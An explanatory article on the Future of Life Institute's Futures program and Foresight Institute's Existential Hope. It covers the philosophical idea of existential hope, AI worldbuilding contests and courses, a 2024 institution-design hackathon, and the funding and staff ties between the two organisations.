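# The FLI Futures Program, Existential Hope and Other Efforts to Describe Good Futures with AI

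## The two programs and the idea of existential hope

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Foresight Institute are nonprofits that each run a program for describing good futures with advanced technology, especially AI. FLI's is called the Futures program, and Foresight's is called Existential Hope. FLI is otherwise best known for warning that AI could end in catastrophe, and Foresight for four decades of advocacy for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms. The phrase "existential hope" began as a technical term in a four-page philosophical report, where it had a narrower meaning than it usually does now.

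### What existential hope means

An existential risk is, roughly, a chance of something that would wreck humanity's whole future. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to improve on that definition and in the process came up with the opposite idea, existential hope.

"Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" argues that equating existential catastrophe with extinction is too narrow. It gives the example of a totalitarian regime that rules the earth for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. The eruption causes the extinction, but the regime had already done most of the damage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept of existential risk, defined it more broadly to include the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. His definition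 covers this regime but has trouble with one from which there is a slight chance of escape. If people do escape, the loss was never permanent, so no existential catastrophe took place, even though everyone had the strongest reasons to prevent the takeover.

Their solution uses expected value, which is the sum of the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability. An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys a large fraction of expected value. The opposite is an existential eucatastrophe, an event that leaves much more expected value than before. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe.

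Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flourishing future is worth 100 units, every other future is worth nothing, and humanity has an even chance of flourishing. The expected value of the future is then 50. Next, the regime takes over, leaving a 2% chance of an escape that would restore the even odds. Expected value drops to 2% of 50, which is 1. If people overthrow the regime, expected value rises from 1 back to 50. That rise is the eucatastrophe, and the 2% chance of it was the existential hope. If the regime instead eliminates the chance of escape, expected value falls from 1 to 0, and humanity has suffered a second existential catastrophe.

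Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought the world had probably seen at least one eucatastrophe, the origin of life. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Greaves (2023) tightened the definition to require a gain at least comparable to the existing expected value of humanity's future. She counted the industrial revolution as a plausible past case, and the settlement of space or "friendly" advanced AI as possible future ones.

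Greaves also asked whether working for existential hope differs from working against existential risk. Often it does not. Suppose the future is worth 100 if advanced AI turns out well and 20 if it doesn't. At even odds, the expected value is 60, so success would add 40 and failure would subtract 40. Anything that makes success more likely then both reduces risk and raises hope. The two differ more when the odds are uneven. If success is already 95% likely, it would add only 4 while failure would subtract 76, so the work is nearly all risk reduction. At 5%, success would add 76 and failure would subtract only 4, so the work is nearly all about hope. Whether a project serves hope or reduces risk therefore depends partly on how pessimistic one was to begin with.

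She was also unsure how much anyone can do to bring about eucatastrophes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had given an example of raising existential hope: efforts to make the world robustly prepared for whatever comes. Greaves found the connection unclear, because if what comes is mostly danger, such preparation is just an indirect way of reducing risk.

Outside philosophy, the term is used more loosely. The newsletter of Foresight's program, introduced in Existential Hope's *What if the future could actually be good?*, defines it as the belief that people can build a future in which humanity flourishes as well as survives. The journalist Richard Fisher, writing for Big Think, describes existential hope as the idea that radical turns for the better are possible if people commit to them, and argues that we therefore have a duty to prepare for them. These definitions describe attitudes, whereas the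 2015 definition describes a probability. This matters for judging the programs because a podcast or a contest could make many people more hopeful without changing the odds of a good future.

### The Future of Life Institute and its Futures program

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014. According to *Our mission*, FLI wants powerful new technologies to do good for living things and tries to keep them from causing disasters on a vast scale. Its current concerns include advanced AI, militarized AI and nuclear war. In September 2026, *Our people* listed 40 staff, of whom 22 worked on policy and four on Futures.

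FLI planned from early on to describe hopeful futures. An older mission statement, preserved in Partnership on AI's *Future of Life Institute*, mentions "developing optimistic visions of the future". FLI ended 2018 with a podcast on existential hope, which Conn (2018) summarised in *Planning for Existential Hope*. On the podcast, FLI co-founder Max Tegmark complained that the rush to make technology powerful had led people to neglect how to steer it and where they wanted to go with it. FLI held a contest for imagined future worlds in 2022 and launched the Futures program in 2023.

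Emilia Javorsky, a physician, directs the program. Anna Yelizarova leads special projects, William Jones is an associate, and Brian Boyd handles relations with religious groups in the United States. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Futures* page, the team uses storytelling, worldbuilding, scenario planning, research and forecasting to explore possible futures. Its stated plan is to work out which paths lead to the good ones, then identify the policies, decisions and institutions those paths require.

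The program has four projects. Only the one on positive visions is mainly about telling stories, and it includes the contests, courses, podcasts and scenario websites. Another helps religious groups express their own hopes and fears about AI, on the grounds that most people belong to a traditional religion while strategic discussion of AI largely ignores what those religions teach. Not all of the essays FLI has published under this project call for more AI. A 2024 Islamic contribution argues that a good future is one in which individuals and communities can still refuse it. The other two projects are closer to ordinary policy work. One looks for institutions and markets that would stop AI from concentrating wealth and control, and the other looks for tools and institutions that would keep society stable through rapid change.

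The program also gives grants. In 2024, it offered $15,000 each for two kinds of paper (Jones, 2024, *Realising Aspirational Futures*). The first kind would assess what AI had done so far, and could do by 2030, for the United Nations' goals on poverty, health, energy and climate. The second would design global institutions for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Jones defined as a system that outperforms human experts across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

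### Foresight Institute and Existential Hope

Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler founded Foresight in Palo Alto in 1986, the year Drexler published *Engines of Creation*. In the book, he predicted machines that would assemble products atom by atom, making goods cheap and letting doctors repair the body cell by cell. He also described what could go wrong, most famously "gray goo", swarms of tiny self-copying machines running out of control. According to MIT Technology Review, the founders thought rapid change was inevitable and wanted to organise discussion of its consequences.

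Foresight Institute was describing the future in detail long before it had a program for doing so. Its own history mentions a popular 1991 book, *Unbounding the Future*, that used scenarios to explain nanotechnology, and a 198-page 2007 roadmap that traced research steps from existing laboratory methods to atomically precise manufacturing. AI was part of this work from the start, since Drexler expected automated design and atomic manufacturing to work together.

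Existential Hope began as a side project of Allison Duettmann, now Foresight's chief executive, who took the name from Cotton-Barratt and Ord. It was founded in 2017, according to her biography at the Lifeboat Foundation. When Moore (2018) reviewed the website in August 2018, it consisted of 24 reading lists in Google Docs, open to comments from anyone. The lists covered subjects from life extension to Nietzsche and Sartre, and each included suggestions for action.

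In January 2022 elte (2022), a member of the team rebuilding the site, called it "long dormant" in a forum post, *What would you say gives you a feeling of existential hope*, and asked readers what the new version should contain. Judging by Foresight Institute's *Re-launching Existentialhope.com*, the team settled on a monthly "Hope Drop" consisting of a podcast episode, a digest of news, a bounty for hopeful work, and a digital artwork sold as an NFT, a token of ownership recorded on a blockchain.

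A workshop in San Francisco followed in February 2023, with Ord among the speakers. *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023) records six scenarios that the participants wrote. In one, people live in spaceships with fish ponds and zero-gravity sports. Another, titled "Flying Cows", has unlimited clean energy and airborne e-bikes. The scenarios are agreeable and run a paragraph or a page each, but they pass quickly over the hard parts. "Flying Cows", for instance, describes corporate control of AI as a massive challenge that people overcame, but does not explain how.

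Beatrice Erkers, who co-wrote that report, now directs the program, and Foresight Institute's *Beatrice Erkers* lists her as its co-founder. She and Duettmann host the podcast, whose guests have included the physicist David Deutsch and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The program supports seven early-career scientists and entrepreneurs a year as fellows, according to Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope*. In 2025 it added a free online course, Worldbuilding Hopeful Futures with AI. In *elteerkers's Quick takes*, elte wrote that the course was for newcomers, especially those without a technical background, and would probably hold few new ideas for people already worried about AI. A worldbuilding challenge with cash prizes followed in 2026.

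### The argument for picturing good futures

Both programs give much the same argument for this work. They say that gloomy pictures of the future crowd out hopeful ones, and that people cannot work towards a future they have not imagined. They conclude that somebody should describe good futures in enough detail to guide people's actions.

FLI and Foresight make different versions of the claim about gloom. FLI's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* calls media depictions of the future "overwhelmingly dystopian", while Foresight thinks attention in general goes mostly to threats. In the 2022 forum post, elte made the same complaint about effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible, saying that they identify dangers but seldom offer anything to aim for instead. Both versions are empirical. A researcher could check FLI's by counting the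 dystopian depictions in a sample of films, novels and news stories, but FLI offers no such count, and a count of films would reveal little about how effective altruists spend their time.

The claim about steering is also empirical, and the argument depends more on it. Taken literally, it is false. Nobody planned the industrial revolution from a picture of the world it would produce, yet Greaves counts it as a plausible eucatastrophe. The weaker claim that a clear picture makes a good outcome more likely is easier to believe. FLI's evidence is *Star Trek*, which it credits with inspiring real inventions. But this is one success chosen in hindsight, and science fiction has also imagined many things nobody built.

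Duettmann said on FLI's podcast in 2018 that she wanted her website to "generate common knowledge" so that people could coordinate. Common knowledge, in the strict sense, means that everyone knows something and also knows that the others know it. A thousand people who privately want the same future may each do nothing because they see no sign that the rest would join in. A widely shared picture of that future could give them one. She and FLI also argue that fatalism paralyses people and hope moves them to act. That may be right, but a sufficiently pleasant picture might equally persuade people that the problems are already being dealt with.

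FLI has itself noticed that hope can backfire. Jones wrote in 2024 that promises of AI curing diseases or ending poverty help drive the race between companies to build ever more powerful systems, and that this race raises the risks. By his account, some hopeful stories make catastrophe more likely. He proposes specifying which benefits AI can deliver and what kind of AI each would take. If a narrow medical system is enough to find a cure, the cure is no reason to build AGI. This is a better argument for detail than the one about steering, and it also applies to the programs' own output. Their pictures of good futures should specify what kind of AI produced them, because otherwise they could be used to promote any kind.

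Even if both empirical claims hold, the conclusion also requires a value judgment about which futures are good. And describing futures has to achieve more than the same money and effort would elsewhere, such as in FLI's own policy work.

### Worldbuilding and backcasting

Worldbuilding is the design of a detailed and internally consistent fictional world, including its technology, economy, government and daily life. Novelists and game designers developed the craft. Gaia Dempsey, an entrepreneur who explained it in FLI's 2018 podcast, gave as examples Tolkien's Middle-earth and online games in which millions of people trade and socialise. She said that over the previous decade practitioners had begun to use it with real communities to explore how those communities might want to change. The need for consistency makes the work rigorous, because someone who writes that machines do all the work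 must also decide who owns the machines and how people support themselves. Dempsey also valued worldbuilding as a group activity, because a group can keep several accounts of the same world without having to choose between them.

A built world describes a future but not how to reach it. Backcasting works out the steps by starting from the future one wants, asking what must have happened just before it, and repeating until the chain reaches the present. Forecasting starts from present trends and works out what they make likely. One of the 2023 workshop scenarios, "Good Singularity", shows the beginnings of a backcast. Its goal is a peaceful and prosperous world in fifty years, with technology advancing in line with human values, and it lists what people should see after ten years: fewer wars, faster-growing activist groups, and higher approval ratings for Congress. These are signs of progress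 toward the goal, but a finished backcast would also have to explain who ended the wars and how.

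## How the worldbuilding exercises work

FLI and Foresight have used much the same exercise since 2019. The organisers fix a few facts about a future year, and participants invent the rest of the world and explain how it came about. In 2019 participants also had to defend their world against attack, which the later contests did not require.

### Planet 7

In March 2019, 40 or 50 people spent four days in Scotts Valley, California, at the Augmented Intelligence Summit. Foresight Institute announced it as a joint project with FLI, 7th Future (Gaia Dempsey's consultancy) and the Partnership on AI, an alliance of technology companies, academics and civil society groups. Participants worked on "Planet 7", a plausible and aspirational version of Earth in 2045.

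The Future of Life Institute's *Augmented Intelligence Summit* includes the agenda. On the first day, groups invented a character and imagined one day of that person's life. On the second, each group took a single system, such as healthcare, manufacturing or democratic processes, and worked out what Planet 7 would need from it. Everyone then pooled the results, looked for conflicts, and assembled one timeline.

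In Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre, a physicist and FLI co-founder who helped organise the summit, later explained why it helps to start with one person's day. His example was self-driving cars. It is easy to say that 2045 has them, but a writer who puts a character in one has to decide who owns it, whether it spies on its passengers, and what happens if they have been drinking.

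The second day was to end with a war game led by Allison Duettmann and her Foresight colleague Lou Viquerat. Over several rounds, red teams would attack Planet 7 with existential risks and blue teams would defend it. People who have just built a world tend to overlook its weaknesses, while opponents look for them. For example, a world may be consistent but collapse when somebody tries to seize power. For the third day, Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) planned a gentler game in which groups living on Planet 7 would pursue goals and find out whether they succeeded, as in Dungeons & Dragons.

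FLI called the summit an experiment, with the hypothesis that a mixed group could inclusively develop a shared, concrete and realistic vision of a good future with AI. The experiment was loose, since FLI did not specify in the published plan what result would count against the hypothesis.

### The 2022 contest

Three years later FLI opened the exercise to anyone. The contest ran from 1 January to 15 April 2022, and Aguirre described its ground rules as similar to the summit's. The scenario is again set in 2045, when AGI has existed for at least five years. Technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is transforming one sector after another. The United States, the European Union and China keep up a steady but uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising fast. There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the future looks bright.

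These rules required a good outcome, and entrants had to explain how it came about. The Future of Life Institute added a note to the launch announcement in January saying that the rules were meant to make people work out how the world could avoid wars, catastrophes and upsets in the balance of power as AGI arrived.

An entry had four parts:

- a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one statistic for every year;
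- two short stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each about a day in someone's life in 2045;
- answers to 14 questions, most of them limited to 250 words;
- an original piece of art, music or video.

Several questions required entrants to address difficult issues directly. They had to say how their world kept AGI safe and controlled, how it avoided an arms race, and whether one AI system was far more powerful than the rest. They also had to give the life expectancy of the richest 1% and the poorest 20%, and name the human rights that were less secure in the United States than they had been in 2022. The workshop scenarios that Foresight collected a year later could pass over such matters in a sentence, but an entrant to FLI's contest who did that would have left a question visibly unanswered.

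FLI advertised a prize purse of $100,000. The listed prizes came to $60,000: $20,000 for the winner, $10,000 for each of two runners-up, $2,000 for each of five third-placed entries and $1,000 for each of ten fourth-placed entries. The judges could award up to $10,000 more at their discretion. The rest depended on a teamwork bonus, which increased the prizes for larger teams and doubled them for teams of five. If five-person teams had won all 18 ranked prizes, FLI would have owed them $120,000.

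According to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams entered, with 352 members from 44 countries. The judges picked 20 finalists, and the public had a month to comment on them before the final ranking. First prize went to a world called "Bridging Demonstration". CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) reported that a joint team from CSER and another Cambridge centre won a second prize.

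The finalists followed the same ground rules but imagined very different worlds. Jackson Wagner, himself a contestant, reviewed them in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. He thought one world, by seven people with backgrounds in AI governance and existential risk, read like a future history that might appear in a UN report. In another, a superintelligent AI designs a fungus that lives inside people and makes them healthier and smarter. A Kenyan team replaced today's countries with "digital nations", and a four-page comic proposed choosing governments by lottery and using AI to talk to animals.

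### Could 2045 be so calm?

Some readers of the launch announcement thought the rules contradicted each other. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and with it a singularity (technological change so fast that the world becomes unrecognisable). On that view, no plausible story could obey the rules. Others doubted that AGI could arrive without upsetting the balance of power, and one worried that readers would learn the wrong assumptions from the stories.

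One of the organisers replied that the rules were deliberately conservative, to make the scenario interesting but not too interesting. Keeping the rest of the world roughly as it was let entrants vary one thing at a time, and later contests could try more radical assumptions. The organiser added that a rapid takeoff was not guaranteed, since forecasters on Metaculus then gave about a 20% chance that superintelligence would arrive more than five years after AGI. This was only a modest defence of the premise, because the same forecast made a shorter gap about four times as likely.

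Another commenter tried to defend the premise with a calculation. Suppose AI speeds up economic growth gradually, so that the world economy doubles over eight years before it first doubles over two years. Doubling in eight years means growing by about 9% a year, roughly twice the usual rate. If "AGI" refers to the AI that exists halfway through those eight years, the remaining four years and the two-year doubling that follows leave at least six years between AGI and the singularity, enough to satisfy the five-year rule. A critic answered that growth on that scale would itself cause massive disruption, which seems right.

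The premise also works only if AGI arrives close to 2040. If AGI arrives in 2030, the familiar balance of power has to survive for 15 years. AI has advanced so quickly since 2022 that an early date now seems much more plausible, which makes the premise harder to accept. GPU World's 2026 story contest, *What if the world had one GPU per person?*, avoided this problem by leaving out AGI. The organisers wanted stories about a "mundane" 2040 in which everyone has access to a top AI model, so they told writers to imagine that progress at the frontier stopped on 1 September 2026, and that AI went on getting faster and cheaper without ever becoming superhuman.

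### Foresight's courses

Foresight turned the exercise into a course. The first version of the course looked ahead to 2045, like FLI's contest, and came with a challenge. "Cities of Orare", discussed below, won. The runner-up, "Rising Choir", has a humanoid robot in every household, abundant solar power, and a communication system that draws more people into democratic decisions, according to Existential Hope.

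The free course that followed in 2025, made with the Future of Life Institute, moved the date to 2035 and changed the premise. In Existential Hope's *Worldbuilding AI Futures Course Worksheet*, AI is still a tool under human direction and is speeding up work in medicine, energy, materials and space. But automation has badly disrupted office work, support such as a universal basic income hasn't kept up, and the benefits of AI are spread unequally.

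FLI had entrants assume a bright future and explain how people had kept AGI under control, whereas Foresight gives participants a troubled society to improve and has them assume that AI is under control. The shorter horizon and the absence of AGI make Foresight's world easier for a beginner to imagine and avoid the objection about upheaval. But they also let a participant finish the course without having thought about how people would keep a very capable AI in check.

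The course takes about an hour and a half and has five modules. Participants start with something that gives them hope and turn it into a one-sentence vision. They choose a technology, decide who develops it, and say whether the AI involved is "Tool AI", which assists people, or "Replacement AI". In the third module they list their values and design a way of governing that upholds at least two of them. In the fourth they practice backcasting, which means working backward from the future they imagined to the present, and in the fifth they summarize the finished world. Beatrice Erkers listed a dozen guest lecturers in *We made a course about AI, the future & hope*, including the economist Anton Korinek on jobs and the historian and novelist Ada Palmer on storytelling.

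The backcasting is fairly light. Participants describe their 2035, then work forwards, saying what happened in 2030, what happened in 2033 and what marked success in 2035. They also name an obstacle, some alternative paths and one action that somebody could take today. Unlike FLI's contestants, who had to account for every year, they say almost nothing about the years between now and 2030, when anyone using the plan would have to begin.

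The exercises also keep some elements of a war game. Participants write a short critique of their own plan, saying which part is too idealistic and how to make it more realistic, and one of the guest lectures is about red teaming. Self-criticism is useful, but it is a weaker test than facing an opponent, because people rarely see the flaw that would make their own idea fail.

In May 2026, Existential Hope announced the AI Futures Challenge, a $10,000 contest for people who had taken the course, with entries due by 30 June. Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* sets out the rules and prizes. The best world would win $5,000, and prizes of $1,000 each would go to the best visuals, technology, institution and transformed sector, and to the most inspiring vision. Entrants had to be at least 16, could work alone or in a team, and could use AI tools. The program's staff were to review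 the entries and announce the winners in mid-July.

The judges had four criteria. Imagination meant showing them something new. An ambitious world still had to be close enough to the present that a reader could trace a path to it. Coherence meant that technology, society, daily life and conflict fitted together. Hopefulness meant that the world was good without being perfect or naive. Only the ambition criterion relates to whether the world could come about, and a contestant could meet it with a path that is easy to follow but very unlikely.

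### Two winning worlds

"Hall of Mirrors" won a third prize in FLI's contest, and "Cities of Orare" came first in Foresight's earlier challenge. Both describe 2045 and are largely about whether people can still agree on what is true.

Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, devised "Hall of Mirrors" with Matija Franklin and Bryce Hidysmith. He discussed it in an episode of the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023), a podcast series about eight of the contest's worlds. In this world, DeepMind keeps the only AGI, Siren, in strict quarantine. Siren composes music and has written a few books on carefully chosen subjects. Even people who only listen to the music are screened first and monitored afterwards. All other AI is narrower but can do almost any office job.

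This scenario is an ingenious answer to the ground rules. In it, AGI has existed for years without radically changing the world, because hardly anyone is allowed access to it. Vassar told the Future of Life Institute's interviewer that giving Siren any more influence would end the world almost immediately.

Ordinary life has improved greatly. Energy is nearly free, travel is cheap, medicine is better, and most people learn four or five times faster. But people live in separate media bubbles, and Vassar imagined hundreds of millions of them trapped in pornographic worlds under the effective control of AI. Most people have more debts than assets. In the United States, almost no one except four companies can still organise anything on a large scale. Cryptocurrency has made wealth so hard to trace that kidnapping gangs keep some of the best records of who is rich, and start-ups buy those records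 to find investors.

Vassar considered this close to a best case. He gave such a system a more than 70% chance of collapsing well before 2045, and called it "extremely contrived" that AGI could arrive even this fast and people could still handle it carefully enough to survive. By his own account, the quarantine delays the problem of controlling AGI without solving it, and someone will eventually need a more permanent solution.

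"Cities of Orare" describes a more optimistic world, in which AI makes prediction markets, called Orare, more powerful. People bet on future events in these markets, and the prices serve as estimates of how likely those events are. According to Existential Hope's summary, the markets spread across Africa and then the world, improve democracy, policy and the distribution of wealth, and bring large gains in health and income. Wagner's own entry to FLI's contest also relied on prediction markets, which helped governments make wiser decisions before anyone built a superintelligence.

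The Orare world assumes that governments go wrong largely because they lack good forecasts, and that they would act on better ones. The first assumption is reasonable in many cases. The second is more doubtful, since a government may keep a policy it knows will fail because its supporters like it. A market can estimate how much a tax would raise the incomes of the poor, but it can't settle how much the rich should give up for that. When the podcast's interviewer asked Vassar why AI in his world doesn't help people agree on facts and goals, he replied that it is very good at promoting whatever goals its designers choose, and that these mostly consist of buying things. The summary of "Cities of Orare" does not explain what stops the owners of the markets from promoting their own goals in the same way.

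Neither world shows how people could safely use an AGI. Vassar's characters lock theirs away, and in the Orare summary, AI appears only as a way to improve the markets.

### What the exercises have achieved

FLI gave four goals for the contest when it launched it: to get people thinking more positively about the future, find ideas for its policy work and other projects, meet collaborators outside its usual network, and improve its messaging.

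The best evidence concerns ideas and comes from the summit. FLI said in 2022 that several of its ongoing policy initiatives had begun there. Aguirre gave the example of AI assistants with a fiduciary duty to their users, which participants came up with while imagining Planet 7. Such assistants would have to act in the user's interest, as a lawyer must for a client. He said this idea had led to two published papers and to new initiatives that FLI was considering, and he doubted it would have come up otherwise. Two papers are a respectable result for a four-day meeting, but much less than several ongoing policy initiatives. On its results page for the 2022 contest, FLI still describes real-world initiatives as something it hopes the worlds will inspire.

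The contest had mixed success in finding new collaborators. Entries from 44 countries suggest that people well outside FLI's circle heard about it, and the Kenyan finalists were the sort of people FLI wanted to find. Yet some of the most successful entrants already had close ties to FLI. CSER, which shared a second prize, had supplied a speaker for the 2019 summit, and Vassar had run one of the oldest organisations in the field. The contest did help FLI to meet screenwriters. Jones (2022), in *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*, announced a follow-up competition with the Writers Guild of America East and Hollywood, Health & Society, a group that advises the entertainment industry. Writers were to submit the pilot of a television series about a future that most people would like to live in and that could be reached from the present.

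The messaging goal rested on a theory about how people respond to risk. FLI feared that vivid warnings make people react to the possibility of disaster, however unlikely, and turn against a technology altogether. In its view, reassurance that something can be done about the danger doesn't help much, because it gives people no reason to accept any risk. FLI thought people needed to hear what they stood to gain, and hoped the winning worlds would supply examples. "Hall of Mirrors" would be poorly suited to that purpose. FLI also tells podcast listeners that it does not endorse the ideas in any of the worlds, which is sensible for a contest but makes the worlds awkward to use as its own message.

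Another goal is to make people think more positively. FLI's published results count teams, people, countries and finalists, and Foresight's gallery had close to 80 worlds in June 2026, at least one of them a test entry. These figures only measure participation. Even a survey of entrants would reveal little, because people who enter a contest about hopeful futures were probably fairly hopeful already. A better test would give the winning stories to a random half of a group of readers, give the other half something unrelated, and compare their views and actions some months later.

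One person who took Foresight's course wrote that creating a vision of the future "felt really empowering". Vassar said that building his world was a lot of fun and made some of his thinking more concrete, but that his basic sense of where things were going had hardly changed since 2020.

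## Shared people, money and promotion

FLI has funded Existential Hope since at least 2022, and the two programs have worked on several projects together. Their staff also judge each other's events and appear on each other's podcasts.

### Money

FLI has awarded Foresight at least four grants, which add up to $2,022,000.

| Year of award | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1,000,000 | Not clearly restricted, but FLI's summary describes Existential Hope |
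| 2023 | $290,000 | Existential Hope and Tech Trees, Foresight's maps of the steps towards future technologies |
| 2024 | $247,000 | A worldbuilding course and toolbox |
| 2025 | $485,000 | Expanding Existential Hope |

FLI made the latest grant in 2025, the year covered by Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants*. Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2026) is dated 17 July 2026, the day FLI published its whole list of 2025 grants. FLI wants the money to produce "compelling, actionable visions" with more participation from around the world. FLI does not state how long the money should last, or whether any of it paid for AI Pathways, a pair of scenarios that Existential Hope published in August 2025.

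The $1 million award is part of Future of Life Institute's *2022 Grants*, but FLI did not publish the amount until July 2023, in *Foresight Institute* (2023). FLI announced the $290,000 grant that October. Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* lists only highlights and omits the course grant, which appears in FLI's tax filing, reproduced by the data site Siviq. FLI may have made other grants that its lists leave out.

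These sums have mattered much more to Foresight than to FLI. Foresight's revenue in 2022 was about $2.4 million, according to Siviq, so the first grant would have been about 42% of that if all the money arrived that year. By 2024 its revenue had reached $9.4 million, and the course grant was less than 3% of it. Foresight could probably now manage without FLI, but Existential Hope is only one of its programs and is likely to be more dependent on FLI. FLI spent $8.4 million on grantmaking in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2026), and the course grant was about 3% of that.

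The institutes also share donors. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, co-founded FLI and sits on its board. He gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which evaluates applications and advises donors on where to give. The fund recommended that he give Foresight $51,000 in its 2024 round, $175,000 in 2025 and $769,000 in 2026, when it also listed a separate $293,000. In the 2026 round it recommended a further $51,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz has been the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which gave FLI general support every year from 2017 to 2020. Both men's donations to Foresight are for general support, so it is unclear how much reaches Existential Hope.

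Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a large gift to FLI in 2021, and part of it became an endowment. FLI raised only about $85,000 in 2024 and covered the rest of its $17.4 million in spending from that endowment, so most of the money for the course probably came from his gift. He also contributed to the half of AI Pathways about d/acc (decentralized, democratic, defensive acceleration), his proposal for speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power.

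### The 2024 hackathon

Foresight, in partnership with FLI, hosted 61 people at San Francisco's Salesforce Tower on 5 and 6 February 2024 to design institutions for transformative AI. *Existential Hope Transformative AI Institution Design Hackathon* (Erkers, 2024) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

The participants first identified 36 goals. They sorted these into six categories and voted on them, with three votes each. Global governance and cooperation came first with 40 votes, followed by the ethical and safe development of AI with 31. They then looked for existing institutions that served each goal, and for gaps.

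Teams formed around the nine proposals that seemed most workable. After a round of red-teaming, each team built a prototype small enough to finish at the event, such as a draft policy, a survey or a test case. They also had to plan how the prototype could grow into a working institution, with milestones, a rough timeline and a budget.

Six judges scored the results from 1 to 100 on expected impact, feasibility and the quality of the prototype. The Flourishing Foundation won $10,000 for its plan to measure how AI products affect well-being and certify the good ones. Two runners-up received $5,000 each. One would coordinate worldwide public deliberation on AI and other pressing issues, and the other was an institution that would write scenarios about neglected AI futures. The other six proposals included a standard process for evaluating AI systems before launch and the SECHI Institute, which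 proposed software for managing the Earth by model predictive control, a method engineers use to run industrial plants.

The exercise was more demanding than worldbuilding in one respect, because teams had to build the first piece of a new institution and estimate what the rest would cost. A worldbuilder can just write that the institution solved a problem by 2035. The prizes were meant to pay for further work, but $10,000 doesn't employ anyone for long. A two-day prototype can also show little about whether governments or companies would cooperate with the finished institution.

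Three of the six judges came from the organisers: Anthony Aguirre and Emilia Javorsky from FLI, and Christine Peterson from Foresight. The others worked at Anthropic, Schmidt Futures and a biotechnology company. Anna Yelizarova of FLI was one of the five mentors. Future visioning and scenario planning had tied for the fewest votes among the participants, with 14, yet the scenario institution shared second place. Judges from two institutes that make scenarios may have favoured it, or the team may simply have done good work, since the participants voted on goals and the judges scored prototypes. When participants listed existing institutions in that category, they included FLI and Metaculus, a forecasting platform that Aguirre co-founded.

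### Who counts what as its own

FLI's web page for positive visions of the future lists seven sub-projects, including the hackathon, the 2025 worldbuilding course and AI Pathways. Foresight presents the course and AI Pathways as Existential Hope projects.

The course is a clear example of the overlap. FLI calls it the "Foresight Worldbuilding Course", and the Foresight Institute credits FLI as its partner in creating it. FLI's contributions included the $247,000 for design and a guest lecture by Aguirre.

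It is less clear whose project AI Pathways is. FLI attributes the scenarios to the Foresight Institute but lists them among its own sub-projects. Foresight's launch announcement mentions FLI only as the employer of two contributors, so readers could not tell from it that FLI considered the project partly its own. A comparison of what the two programs have produced could therefore count the same work twice.

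### People and podcasts

The exchange of guests began before any of the known grants. Duettmann, Aguirre and Gaia Dempsey were among the six guests on FLI's December 2018 podcast, *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond*, and all three took part in the Planet 7 summit three months later.

Another guest, Anders Sandberg, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt and Ord had written their definition of existential hope. In the article Conn published alongside the episode, Sandberg explained the term as the possibility that "the future is grander than we expect", which is close to the 2015 definition.

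Foresight later devoted an episode, *Worldbuilding*, to FLI's contest, with Aguirre and Yelizarova as guests. It also hosted FLI's Richard Mallah for a talk on whether aligned AGI (AGI that reliably does what people want) could help create a flourishing future. After the hackathon, FLI published an article about the three winning institutions, and Foresight interviewed the first of them for *The Flourishing Foundation at the Transformative AI Hackathon*.

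In 2025 FLI interviewed Duettmann and then Beatrice Erkers on its podcast. Erkers discussed AI Pathways for more than an hour, including the drawbacks of decentralisation and whether its two scenarios could be combined. Foresight invited Aguirre onto its own podcast to "stress test" the Tool AI scenario, in which powerful AI assists people and stays under their control. They discussed incentives, legal liability and whether such a future could come about. Aguirre knows the subject well, but he had helped with the scenario, and someone who hadn't would have been a better tester.

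Several other contributors to AI Pathways already had connections to the programs. Cotton-Barratt and the economist Anton Korinek worked on the Tool AI scenario. FLI had given the University of Virginia $109,564 in 2024 to support Korinek's research. Javorsky, Duettmann, Peterson and Deger Turan contributed to the d/acc scenario. Turan had attended the hackathon as president of the AI Objectives Institute, which FLI's *2023 Grants* lists as a recipient.

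By 2025 Turan had moved to Metaculus. Foresight chose Metaculus to host forecasting questions about milestones in the two scenarios, with $5,000 for the eight people who wrote the best comments. Having strangers forecast the milestones is a good way to get outside opinions, even if the platform belongs to the same circle. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommended $750,000 of Tallinn's money for Metaculus in 2025.

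### Are the programs independent?

Both organizations have strong practical reasons to cooperate. FLI has only four people working on Futures, so paying Foresight for a course is easier than building one from scratch. Foresight gets money and access to FLI's audience, which includes more than 70,000 newsletter subscribers. Few people work on hopeful scenarios for AI, so some of them are bound to keep meeting.

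Because the programs share people, money and promotion, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group would endorse a claim about AI 70% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. A reader who starts at even odds should be 70% confident after one group endorses the claim, and about 84% confident after a second group studies it independently and agrees. If the second group merely repeats the first, the reader's confidence should stay at 70%.

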